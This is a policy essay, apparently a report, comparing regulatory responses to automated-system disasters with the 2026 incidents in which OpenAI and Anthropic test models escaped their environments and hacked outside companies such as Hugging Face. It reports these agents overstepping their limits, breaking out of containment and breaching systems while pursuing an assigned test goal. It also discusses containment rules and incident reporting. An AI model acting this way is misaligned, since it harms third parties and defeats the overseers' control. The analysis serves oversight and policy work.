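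Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, made the proposal most relevant to the July breach of any witness. He recommended that the law require evaluators inside the companies while they develop models and use them internally. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought courts could already hold companies to account under consumer protection and injury law. He doubted criminal hacking law would always work, because prosecutors may have to prove intent, a standard written for people. He therefore urged strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its product causes even if the developer took care.

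By the next day, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Hawley had said that developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. This standard is easier on companies than Ohm's proposal, but the bill would still cover an escape from a test, because liability would depend on the hacking and not on whether the model was on sale.

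As of early December 2026, none of the three bills had become law. All of them will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Hawley had also introduced a bill with another Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, for federal testing of advanced AI a year before the hearing. In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a problem and several solutions but too little political will.

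### A "morally binding" accord

Much of that will depend on President Trump, whose party controls both chambers of Congress and whose statements have been inconsistent. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Two weeks later he gathered the heads of the leading companies at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

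Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start". The accord mentions future laws or regulations in vague terms and sets no penalties.

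On the same day, Trump signed an executive order that binds federal agencies but covers only terminology. It directs them to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", according to Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

In October Trump announced a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence. In early November, according to Reuters, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". His tone has at times been softer since the summer. But he could sign or veto a modest bill without contradicting these remarks, so they are poor evidence of what he would do.

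### The Commission's questions

When the agents escaped in 2026, the EU's AI Act already required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks) to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes loss of control and cyberattacks among those risks. The duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them exactly a year later, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. The timing was a coincidence, since legislators had set both dates in 2024. These duties started on time, unlike the act's duties for high-risk systems such as benefits software.

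The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and require companies to reduce risks. It can fine a provider €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The Next Web reports that when these powers took effect, the unit that uses them had 36 people.

By early September the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, MLex (2026) reported. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the questions concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The security questions include whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. On October 9 the Commission convened its scientific advisers for a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

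According to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

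### Whether the AI Act covers a test that goes wrong

The companies' best defence may be that the act exempts research, testing and development of models not yet on the market. The exemption makes sense in ordinary cases, because a laboratory should be able to study a dangerous model without first meeting the requirements for selling it. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing models when the breaches happened, so some lawyers think the Commission has no case.

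One reply is that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions. Hugging Face's servers were real-world systems, although OpenAI had not meant to test anything there. The Commission told MLex that using a model inside a company might itself count as placing it on the market. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argues that the act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" for an agent that has left a controlled environment.

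The facts may also help the Commission. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models involved and described only the other, more capable one as pre-release. The exemption would be a weak defence for any model already on the European market at the time.

Still, the argument is uncertain enough to worry supporters of the act. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate it, said that the Commission's plan to judge each incident separately was "not enough for legal certainty". If the exemption does cover such escapes, he wants the act updated, arguing that the danger begins when the technology exists, not when a company releases it. The American vetting framework has the same gap, and the reporting duty in the kill switch bill would too, because they largely leave out the stage at which these models escaped.

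People also disagree about what the Commission could do if it won. Article 93 of the act lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but if the provider refuses, the penalty is a fine. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who advises the Irish government, told MLex that the AI Office could not keep a model off the European market and that fines were the limit of its power. This is a little too pessimistic, given the power to make requests, but right about the final penalty.

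### What the companies changed

The companies moved much faster than any government. OpenAI said in July that it had shut down and encrypted the prototype, restricted researchers' access to it and imposed strict controls on its test infrastructure, which slowed research somewhat. Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity evaluations and tightened its controls over them, according to *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Valverde, 2026). It also halted training for a time and reorganised some of its work, according to an OECD incident database entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

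On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. It also delayed the release of its next major model, Astra. Another lapse followed in September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

That second pause led to more specific rules. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

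OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which other hazardous industries have used for decades. In a safety case, a company must argue from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use, not just show that it followed a list of procedures. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. The first review covers part of the stage that the laws leave out.

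On paper, OpenAI's rules match what went wrong better than anything in Congress. A legislature could hardly have written the 35-second rule, and certainly not by November. But none of the rules pass the adoption test, because OpenAI wrote them for itself and can relax them without asking anyone. Nobody can fine OpenAI for breaking them, and a competitor that finds them expensive need not copy them.

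Voluntary disclosure also lets companies decide what to disclose and when. To their credit, OpenAI came forward, which is how Hugging Face learned who had attacked it, and Anthropic searched its records without being ordered to. But OpenAI was slower to mention the German website, and no regulator had set it a deadline.

Voluntary measures can become binding. The trading halts that followed the flash crash began as proposals from the exchanges, and the SEC made them binding by approving them. No American regulator has a comparable power to approve an AI company's containment rules. In Europe, the Commission could in principle require a provider to adopt such measures if it finds that the act applies.

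### Four accounts of what went wrong

Most press coverage described a rogue model. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) is typical, and Lieu used the same word to promote his bill. "Rogue" suggests rebellion, but OpenAI found that its models were "hyperfocused" on passing the test it had set them. A model can still do harm while pursuing an assigned goal, but here people chose the goal, removed the safeguards and built the container.

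In Elish's "moral crumple zone", a person takes the blame for an automated system's failure. Talk of a rogue model can reverse this, because people blame the model instead and the company looks like another of its victims. Such talk may also flatter the company by implying that its model is very capable. OpenAI's July statement was partly an apology, but it also advertised the company's models by inviting security teams to apply for access to them.

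Hawley blames the escapes on careless developers. The strongest evidence for this is OpenAI's admission about early signals, along with a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. Anthropic also failed to notice three breaches for up to three months. If developers were careless, the natural response is to hold them liable, and they have the money to pay damages.

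Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an ordinary security failure. It said that Irregular, a company it had hired to help with testing, had given the models internet access because of a "misunderstanding" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This explanation is plausible, and it differs from OpenAI's case, in which the models got out of a test environment that was not supposed to allow such access. But it also places part of the fault with a contractor, one of the methods of avoiding blame that Hood describes. If people accept this account, the remedy is better configuration and firmer contracts, and there is little need for a law about AI.

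Others see the escapes as a reason to stop development. On November 12 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five companies to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Axios found later that month that some insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic also think training should stop, while others believe the problems can be fixed. The September lapse strengthens the case for a halt because it happened at a company that had promised strict controls two months earlier. However, the escapes have given advocates of a halt an example more than a new argument. People were calling for a halt long before July, and the lawsuit relies on company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

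Carelessness explains the most, because it applies to both companies and both months. It can't fully explain OpenAI's breach, since ordinary carelessness with less capable models would not have led to a break-in at another company. The explanations are compatible, but each implies a different remedy, and Congress now has a bill for nearly every remedy.

### The four tests

| Measure | Adoption | Fit | Reach | Survival |
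|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | No; a bill, drafted before the breach became public | Partial; exempts structured tests from reporting | Would cover developers of the most powerful models | None |
| Hawley-Murphy liability bill | No; a bill | Partial; acts after the harm | Would cover developers and operators of agents | None |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No; a bill | Goes well beyond the cause | Would cover all advanced development | None |
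| White House accord | No; voluntary | Too vague to judge | Six companies | None |
| OpenAI's containment rules | No; voluntary | Good | OpenAI | None |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | No; adopted in 2024 | Good, unless the research exemption applies | Providers of the most advanced models in the EU | Too early to judge |

The "no" in the adoption column is provisional, because Birkland's two-year window runs until July 2028. Congress took 21 months after the second MAX crash to pass the aircraft certification act. The SEC acted faster, within five weeks of the flash crash, but it already had authority over the exchanges. Even if a rule is adopted this month, nobody can tell before the end of 2031 whether it has survived.

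Judgements of fit are also less certain here than in the older cases, where official inquiries or courts established the cause. The fullest accounts of the Hugging Face breach come from OpenAI and from METR, which worked on terms agreed with OpenAI. A formal investigation by the Commission could compel OpenAI to produce documents that METR had no power to demand.

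## What separated the rules that lasted from those that did not

| Case | Adoption | Fit | Reach | Survival | Time to first binding rule | Dominant blame framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | Yes | Partial | American shares, not futures | Yes, though the audit trail is under revision | Five weeks | A fund and fast traders, then one man |
| MCAS | Yes | Good | All new airliner designs | Mostly; Congress relaxed one deadline | About a week for pilots; 20 months after the second crash for the software | Pilots, then Boeing and the FAA |
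| Robodebt | Yes for officials' conduct, no for automation | Good for hidden legal advice | All federal departments | Too early to judge | About five years | Recipients, then the software, then named officials |
| Dutch benefits | Yes for repayments; Dutch measures on algorithms are mostly voluntary | Good for repayments | Four kinds of benefit | Yes | About three years | Parents, then all three branches of government |
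| Self-driving cars | No clear example | Poor | None | None | None clearly due to either accident | The driver (Uber), the company (Cruise) |
| AI agent escapes | Not yet | None yet | None yet | None yet | None by early December 2026 | "Rogue" models, then careless developers |

Where a case led to several measures, the table gives the ones that came closest to passing. The delays depend on the choice of start date, because neither welfare scandal began on a particular day. The Robodebt count starts in November 2019, when the government conceded that averaging could not prove a debt. The Dutch count starts in 2017, when the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the Eindhoven parents. Counting from the state secretary's resignation in December 2019 would cut the Dutch delay to about seven months.

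### Five explanations

The flash crash and MCAS led to broader and more lasting rules on automated systems than the other cases. Five reasons are plausible: a regulator already had the power to make rules, a technical fix was ready, the cause was clear, the victims had political influence, and the industry stood to gain from restored trust.

Having an existing regulator helps with speed but does not guarantee a lasting rule. The SEC was able to introduce trading halts quickly, while nobody had similar authority over Australian government departments. But NHTSA already set vehicle safety standards when Herzberg died, and it did not make safety assessments for self-driving cars compulsory. The CFTC had authority over the market where the flash crash began, and it dropped its rules for trading algorithms.

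A ready fix can help or hurt the case for a rule. Exchanges had used circuit breakers since the 1987 crash, and Boeing had already built a safer MCAS for its tanker. Uber also had a fix once it got Volvo's automatic brakes working alongside its own software, but no regulator went on to require this of other companies. When a company can repair its own product, much of the pressure for a rule disappears. Boeing's promise of a quick repair after the Lion Air crash reduced that pressure for a few months. But trading halts work only if every exchange stops at once, so the exchanges needed a common rule.

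Of the five factors, a clear cause is the weakest predictor of a lasting rule. Regulators adopted the first trading halts before they had explained the flash crash, and researchers still dispute parts of the explanation. The NTSB reconstructed the Tempe crash to a fraction of a second, and Robodebt resulted from one unlawful formula, yet neither led to a general rule about the technology. A clear cause does seem to help rules fit the problem. The best-fitting rules in the table followed the discovery of specific faults in MCAS and the Dutch repayment rule.

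The relatives of those who died in the MAX crashes had political weight, and eventually so did the Dutch parents. But Australia still has no general law on automated decisions, even though Robodebt had hundreds of thousands of victims and a new government was eager to expose what its predecessor had done. The investors who lost money in the flash crash never organised, yet they got new rules in five weeks. Victims seem to get money and official findings more reliably than they get new rules.

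Exchanges want investors to trust them, and they proposed the halts themselves. Boeing needed regulators to let the MAX fly again. Trading firms had little to gain from showing the CFTC their source code, and they defeated that proposal. Industry self-interest explains the outcomes well for private companies, but it doesn't explain the Dutch benefits law, which no industry was asking for and which passes all four tests.

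### What six cases can rule out

Each explanation fails in at least one case, so the answer may be a combination. Six cases are too few to identify it, because five conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and six cases can show at most six. The flash crash and MCAS also share three of the conditions: a regulator with power, a ready fix and an industry that wanted to regain trust. The table cannot show which of the three mattered, or whether reform needed all of them.

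Even a few cases can refute a strong claim, because one exception is enough. The flash crash shows that regulators don't have to agree on a cause before they adopt a rule that lasts. Tempe shows that a thorough investigation and a ready fix are not enough to produce one. But the table can't be used to estimate how often disasters lead to rules, since the cases are all famous. A fix is also easier to call "ready" once somebody has adopted it, which probably makes having a ready fix look like a better explanation than it is.

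### Whether blame predicts the rule

Whom people blame for a disaster predicts what a new rule will cover better than it predicts whether there will be one. After the Lion Air crash, many people saw the pilots as the weak point, and the FAA sent a directive to pilots. After the Bulgarian fraud, Dutch politicians blamed fraudsters, and the tax authority set up a team to hunt them. In Australia, blame fell on officials who had hidden legal advice, and the first reforms concerned how officials handle such advice.

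Proposed rules may also shape how people explain a disaster, because someone with a bill already drafted will promote the explanation that suits it. The AI Kill Switch Act was ready before the public knew of any breach.

Blaming an individual seems to narrow reform mainly when it happens early. The cases against the Boeing pilot Forkner and the futures trader Sarao came too late to distract anyone from writing the main rules. The Lion Air crew was blamed early enough to do so, and the blame shifted only after a second crash.

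Aviation also has investigators trained to distrust an explanation that stops at one person. Lupo describes how the analysis of air accidents contributed to the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model. Each defence against an accident is like a slice of cheese, with holes that keep changing in size and position. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. If a pilot starts to take off without clearance, the other holes might be the pilot's tiredness, the airline's decision to pair that pilot with an unsuitable captain, and a shortage of staff in the control centre.

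But the NTSB also examined causes beyond the driver's actions in the Tempe crash, and Arizona still did not adopt the review of test plans that the NTSB recommended. The more important difference is probably that the FAA already had an approval process to amend, whereas Arizona would have had to create one.

### When the state is at fault

Robodebt and the Dutch scandal suggest that a state that has caused harm will eventually pay compensation and hold inquiries, but will be slow to restrict itself by law. Australia and the Netherlands have both committed large sums to redress and held powerful inquiries, but by December 2026 neither had passed a general law of its own on how government may use algorithms.

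The cases differ in who has to obey the new rule. Congress was imposing duties on manufacturers, while a government that writes a law on automated decisions imposes duties on its own departments, including any that hope to save money by automating. Compensation is expensive, but it settles a claim about the past and does not restrict the next project. Companies can face the same consequences as governments, since Boeing also agreed to pay compensation and faced a long congressional investigation. Governments are not always slow, either. The Dutch parliament changed the repayment rule before the cabinet fell.

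This would explain why the strongest constraints on the Dutch and Australian governments came from outside the ministries concerned. A court ended the Dutch SyRI system, a lawsuit ended income averaging in Australia, and the EU wrote the duties that Dutch benefits offices will eventually face. Australia's delay may also be partly due to the difficulty of writing one law for very different systems.

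### MiDAS, a less famous failure

Including Michigan's unemployment fraud system, MiDAS, partly corrects for the fame of the six cases. MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people but drew much less attention than they did.

Michigan wanted an automated system because its unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 and an auditor had found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments, according to Carr (2024) in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The $47 million system began looking for fraud and issuing accusations in October 2013, and it ran for almost two years without active human oversight. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that, because of a fault in importing data, the system often accused people without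 all the information it needed.

The agency demanded penalties of four times the disputed sum, took money from wages and seized tax refunds, the Detroit Free Press' *Michigan Dems say they'll tackle fraud scandal at unemployment agency* (2017) reported. Some people lost their homes or went bankrupt. The state auditor found that many people could not appeal in time because the agency had not notified them properly, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

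The most often quoted error rate, 93%, comes from a state review of cases that the computer had decided (Associated Press, 2017). The completed review covered 62,784 accusations against 49,910 people and reversed about 53,000 of the accusations, or 85%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017).

In December 2017, a little over two years after the agency changed its practices, Michigan passed a package of eight acts. They reduced the penalties for fraud, strengthened protection against identity theft and gave people accused of fraud access to an advocate, the Associated Press reported. One of them, *2017 House Bill 5167 / Public Act 227* (2017), passed by votes of 107 to 0 and 38 to 0.

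Michigan therefore passed the adoption test without worldwide publicity, and faster than Australia. But the Michigan Chamber, the state's main business lobby, had pushed for the package with another purpose. Its announcement, *Governor Signs Chamber Bills Targeting Unemployment Identity Theft* (2018), presents the acts chiefly as protection against impostors who claim benefits in other people's names. Labour groups also supported the package. The agency had settled a lawsuit brought for the United Auto Workers union in February 2017, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). In Kingdon's terms, business had its own reasons for supplying part of the solution to the problem the scandal created.

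Michigan's acts only partly address the problem of false accusations. Lower penalties and an advocate limit the damage from a false accusation but don't make one less likely. *2017 House Bill 5172 / Public Act 232* (2017) also changed the rules on evidence, which may help more, but that change concerns the stage when the agency reconsiders a claim. The acts cover only unemployment insurance. Michigan was still using MiDAS in 2021, when Bridge Michigan quoted a critic who called it the biggest barrier to getting benefits. The victims' lawyers have kept calling for a law that would make agencies accountable for their algorithms and open such systems to public review.

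Compensation took longer than legislation. Claimants sued in 2015, and the state fought them until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they were entitled to damages. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, but Michigan Public (2022) reported that not everyone the system had wrongly accused would qualify. A court approved the settlement in January 2024 for about 3,000 people. Wrongly accused people who didn't qualify had received refunds at most.

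MiDAS fits the pattern of a state that pays late and places only narrow rules on itself. Including it only slightly reduces the bias toward famous cases, because a case that reaches a state's highest court is not obscure. Carr mentions trouble with automated systems in Rhode Island, Arkansas and Idaho, and there must be failures elsewhere that nobody took to court.

### Evidence from other disasters

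Researchers who study other kinds of disaster have more cases to compare, and they also find that responses vary widely. *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The visible damage from the Exxon Valdez tanker spill in Alaska in 1989 ended a fourteen-year deadlock over a law on oil spills. The accident at Three Mile Island had less concrete results because its effects were intangible and the two sides of the nuclear debate were already far apart. The comparison supports the idea that having a proposal ready matters, since the oil spill bill needed little drafting after fourteen years of deadlock.

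*Lessons of Disaster*, a later book by Birkland, examines aviation security, the September 11 attacks, earthquakes and hurricanes. The conditions for change that he considers include media attention, an issue that matters to much of the public, organised advocates and existing policy ideas. He also distinguishes change from learning. *Review of Lessons of Disaster* (Reiners, 2007) explains that policymakers learn only if they deliberately use what a disaster revealed to design better policy. The tests of adoption and fit draw much the same distinction.

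The clearest example of change without learning in Birkland's *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* came after September 11, when Congress moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) into the new Department of Homeland Security. Birkland argues that the emergency response to the attacks had gone reasonably well, and that the failures lay in areas such as intelligence and immigration control. The FBI and the CIA were better placed to prevent an attack, but they stayed outside the department, while FEMA was politically weaker and could not resist the move.

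Some scholars think this reorganisation made the response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 much worse. The Bush administration replied that the storm would have overwhelmed anyone. Either way, the move shows that a reform can fall on the organisation least able to refuse it, whether or not that organisation was at fault.

*Policy Shock* (2017) collects ten case studies of how the United States, Europe and Japan responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Its editors wanted to know how regulation changes after a crisis, and chose cases in which some change had typically followed. Their study therefore can't show how often crises lead to rules, and they don't claim that it does. The concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), suggests that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have led to no significant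 regulatory change. It also points out that Congress created its 1990 programme against acid rain without a preceding crisis.

In *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, Balleisen (2014) listed factors that seemed to separate significant reform from cosmetic reform. Several match the cases here. One is how close a crisis feels, both in distance and in technology and institutions. American regulators treated the Lion Air crash as remote in both ways. Another is repetition, because a second event adds pressure and gives people time to refine their proposals, as the Ethiopian crash did. Balleisen also warned that the process often takes a decade or more. The audit trail took fourteen years, so it may be too early to rule out a general law in Australia.

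These hypotheses come from case studies, with no estimate of how much each factor matters. *Recalibrating Risk* (Wiener, 2014) adds the hypothesis that an accident may cause more scandal in a society that has become safer. That may be another reason why plane crashes change agendas more readily than car crashes.

*Consumer Protection After the Global Financial Crisis* (Balleisen and Jacoby, 2019) turns similar ideas into six things to examine after any crisis. Three are close to explanations tested above: agreement about causes, existing proposals, and the strength of interest groups. The other three are whether key institutions come to see a need for fundamental change, whether reformers face conflicting goals, and whether the reforms last.

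Conflicting goals explain one of the examples well. In 2010 Congress created a bureau to protect consumers of financial products, based on a proposal Elizabeth Warren had published in 2007. But Congress exempted car dealers after car companies, worried about collapsing sales, lobbied hard. It made a similar choice in 2022 when it relaxed the cockpit deadline for Boeing's remaining MAX models. In both cases, protecting the public conflicted with protecting an important industry, and none of the five explanations accounts for that conflict.

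### Which rules were easy to undo

The same study describes Operation Choke Point, in which the Justice Department and other agencies tried to cut fraudulent businesses off from online payments. Its designers used neither a new law nor a formal rule and did little to win public support. Balleisen and Jacoby conclude that this left the operation especially vulnerable to a change of administration.

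FEMA's Project Impact, which began in 1997 and helped communities prepare for natural disasters, ended in a similar way. Seattle suffered relatively little damage in a 2001 earthquake near Olympia, Washington, and supporters credited the project. The Bush administration ended it that year, and members of Congress failed to restore its $25 million in funding. Birkland suggests in *Lessons of Disaster* that it was easy to end partly because it was an executive initiative without a congressional mandate and had few local champions. It was also too new for anyone to prove that it worked.

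NHTSA's crash-reporting order has some of the same weakness, because the agency could loosen it without rewriting a regulation. But a firm legal basis does not guarantee that a rule will last, since the cockpit deadline was in an act of Congress and did not last.

How much continuing effort a rule needs may be a better guide to whether it lasts. Three measures that have lasted need little. The price bands for shares run automatically in the market's own systems. Every MAX that flies has the redesigned MCAS. A Dutch parent who faces an unreasonable demand can invoke the benefits law without waiting for an inspection. The audit trail needs a large budget every year, and the SEC now wants to restructure it. The final check on Boeing's aircraft needed FAA inspectors, who were in short supply, and the FAA has handed the check back to Boeing.

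The market access rule is an exception to this pattern, because it depends on the SEC to enforce it yet has been in force for well over a decade. The pattern also needs to be tested on new cases, since it was drawn from the ones it is supposed to explain. California's new law on driverless cars could provide a test, because its provisions on traffic violations will work only if police officers keep sending notices.

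## How far the record carries over to advanced AI

The disasters compared so far mostly led to rules within one country. Advanced AI may also need agreements between countries, because if one country banned a model, developers could train it in another. Advanced AI could also do irreversible harm. These differences weaken the hope that incidents will bring regulation, but they don't rule it out.

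### Why incidents might move governments

After a visible failure, supporters of a rule can ask officials to prevent a repeat rather than to trust a forecast. Measures that are now unpopular, such as pausing development or restricting releases, might then be open to discussion. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written that much stronger action may be warranted, but only if there is stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. An incident could provide that evidence.

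The months after the Hugging Face breach partly bear this out. In November 2026, 26 members of the House formed a caucus on AI safety. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the founders cited the breach, and that seven of them are Republicans although the White House opposes regulating AI. The AI Kill Switch Act, covered in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), is about as drastic as regulation gets. So the breach did help bring strong measures into discussion, though politicians risk little by joining a caucus or sponsoring a bill.

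### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the ozone hole

The accident at Three Mile Island is as instructive as Chernobyl, the usual example of a warning shot, which came seven years later. On March 28, 1979, a cooling failure at the Pennsylvania plant, made worse by operators' mistakes, partly melted a reactor core. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left their homes. American regulators then stationed at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant, as Ortega (2025) notes in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. The industry also set up its own body to inspect plants. Other countries changed their training and emergency planning but signed no treaty. The accident had not harmed them, and the Americans could fix the weaknesses it exposed without their help.

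When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing until workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. Two treaties could follow quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was already a member. One treaty requires countries to notify others of an accident that could affect them, and the other concerns emergency help. Neither sets rules for designing or running a reactor, so the treaties address the Soviet silence but do little to prevent another explosion.

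The ozone hole is closer to a warning shot, because it alarmed people before it had done much visible harm. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, and the industry resisted regulation for a decade. Scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later. By then the UN's environment programme had laid the groundwork for a treaty, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes and switched to supporting regulation.

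Other shocks led to less. The 2011 Fukushima accident had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but resulted only in a non-binding plan. COVID-19 led to a treaty in 2025, but the treaty took more than three years to negotiate, has no enforcement authority and does not include the United States.

Comparing these cases suggests five conditions that make an international agreement more likely after a shock.

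| Condition | Chernobyl | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An existing institution that rival states trust | The IAEA | None of comparable standing |
| A clear cause | Fallout traced to one reactor | Often unclear |
| Harm across borders | Contamination across much of Europe | Slight so far, but easily possible |
| Political interests that align | Foreign pressure and a Soviet turn towards openness | Weak, because of rivalry with China |
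| A solution ready to use | Rules on notification and assistance | Partly for reporting; not for controlling models |

Working out who caused an AI incident can be hard. Hugging Face announced its breach without knowing whose agents were responsible. Several American banks say they can't tell whether an AI agent in a customer's account is rogue or working for the customer (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*). Even when everyone knows whose agent it was, they can still disagree about whether to blame the model, the test environment or the person who set the task. The flash crash shows that one country's regulators can act before settling such a disagreement, but this is harder for governments that suspect each other.

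The political condition is less favourable than it looks. Baird (2026) points out in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that the heads of the leading AI companies are calling for a slowdown and regulation, while Congress and the president remain far from consensus. This resembles DuPont's change of sides, but DuPont had a substitute to sell. AI companies have no safer product that would let them give up their most powerful models without losing money.

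Rivalry between states is the larger obstacle. It already divided senators at the September hearing on rogue agents, as Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The Cold War didn't prevent the Chernobyl treaties, but neither side gave up much by promising to report accidents. A limit on training AI models would require a country to give up what it sees as an economic and military advantage. A treaty that requires countries to notify each other of AI incidents is therefore much more plausible than one that restrains development.

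There are about as many of these conditions as cases they come from, so they have the same weakness as the explanations tested on the algorithmic disasters. COVID-19 also led to a treaty, though a weak one, despite a bitter dispute about its origin. The conditions are useful as a list of things to prepare, but they can't predict whether a particular shock will produce a treaty.

### Objections to counting on a warning shot

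Holly Elmore, the campaigner who called the hope a myth, argues that a disaster helps only people who are already organised to use it. Suppose an AI system running intensive-care machines kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the common cause, much of the public has settled on another explanation or stopped following the story. In Elmore's view, people take an event as a warning only if they already know what it would mean and what to do next.

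The record supports Elmore on preparation, but the people who are prepared are not necessarily the ones who predicted the disaster. The exchanges had circuit breakers ready in 2010, and Michigan's business lobby used the MiDAS scandal to pass a package aimed mainly at identity theft. AI companies can also have proposals ready in advance. Some of Elmore's readers replied that windows of opportunity still matter for tactics, since campaigners can hold finished proposals in reserve. Elmore agreed, so they differ here mainly in emphasis.

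Gwern objects that people may not recognise a warning when they get one. Gwern calls a warning shot a conclusion, meaning that the idea is circular. People promise to worry once an event convinces them to, without saying which event would. *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* adds that early failures will probably look clumsy or even endearing. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, threatened its users in 2023, people joked about the threats while the company patched the software. Each failure without consequences makes the next one easier to accept, a process that accident researchers call normalization of deviance.

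Even the victim of the July breach wanted less regulation than campaigners did. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents but did not support the kill switch bill, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*. By September he thought existing cyber laws were probably sufficient, as Bolt (2026) reported in *Even After an AI Cyberattack*.

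The best reply to Gwern is to decide in advance which events count. In 2024 an American nuclear plant had to notify regulators because a secondary containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor would melt down. The duty applied whether or not anyone was alarmed. Federal agencies took a similar approach in voluntary guidance on AI in October 2026. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. Such a definition gets the event recorded, but politicians can still ignore the record.

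Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, thinks a shock could make matters worse. It might raise fear without helping anyone understand the problem. Governments might then slow the most careful developers more than the reckless ones, or decide that such a powerful technology deserves far more investment. Bensinger considered a hypothetical shock in 2023, at least a tenth as deadly and tragic as the September 11 attacks. He guessed an 85% chance that it would have no major effect, a 12% chance that it would make things a lot worse and a 3% chance that it would make them a lot better. He stressed that these numbers were very unreliable.

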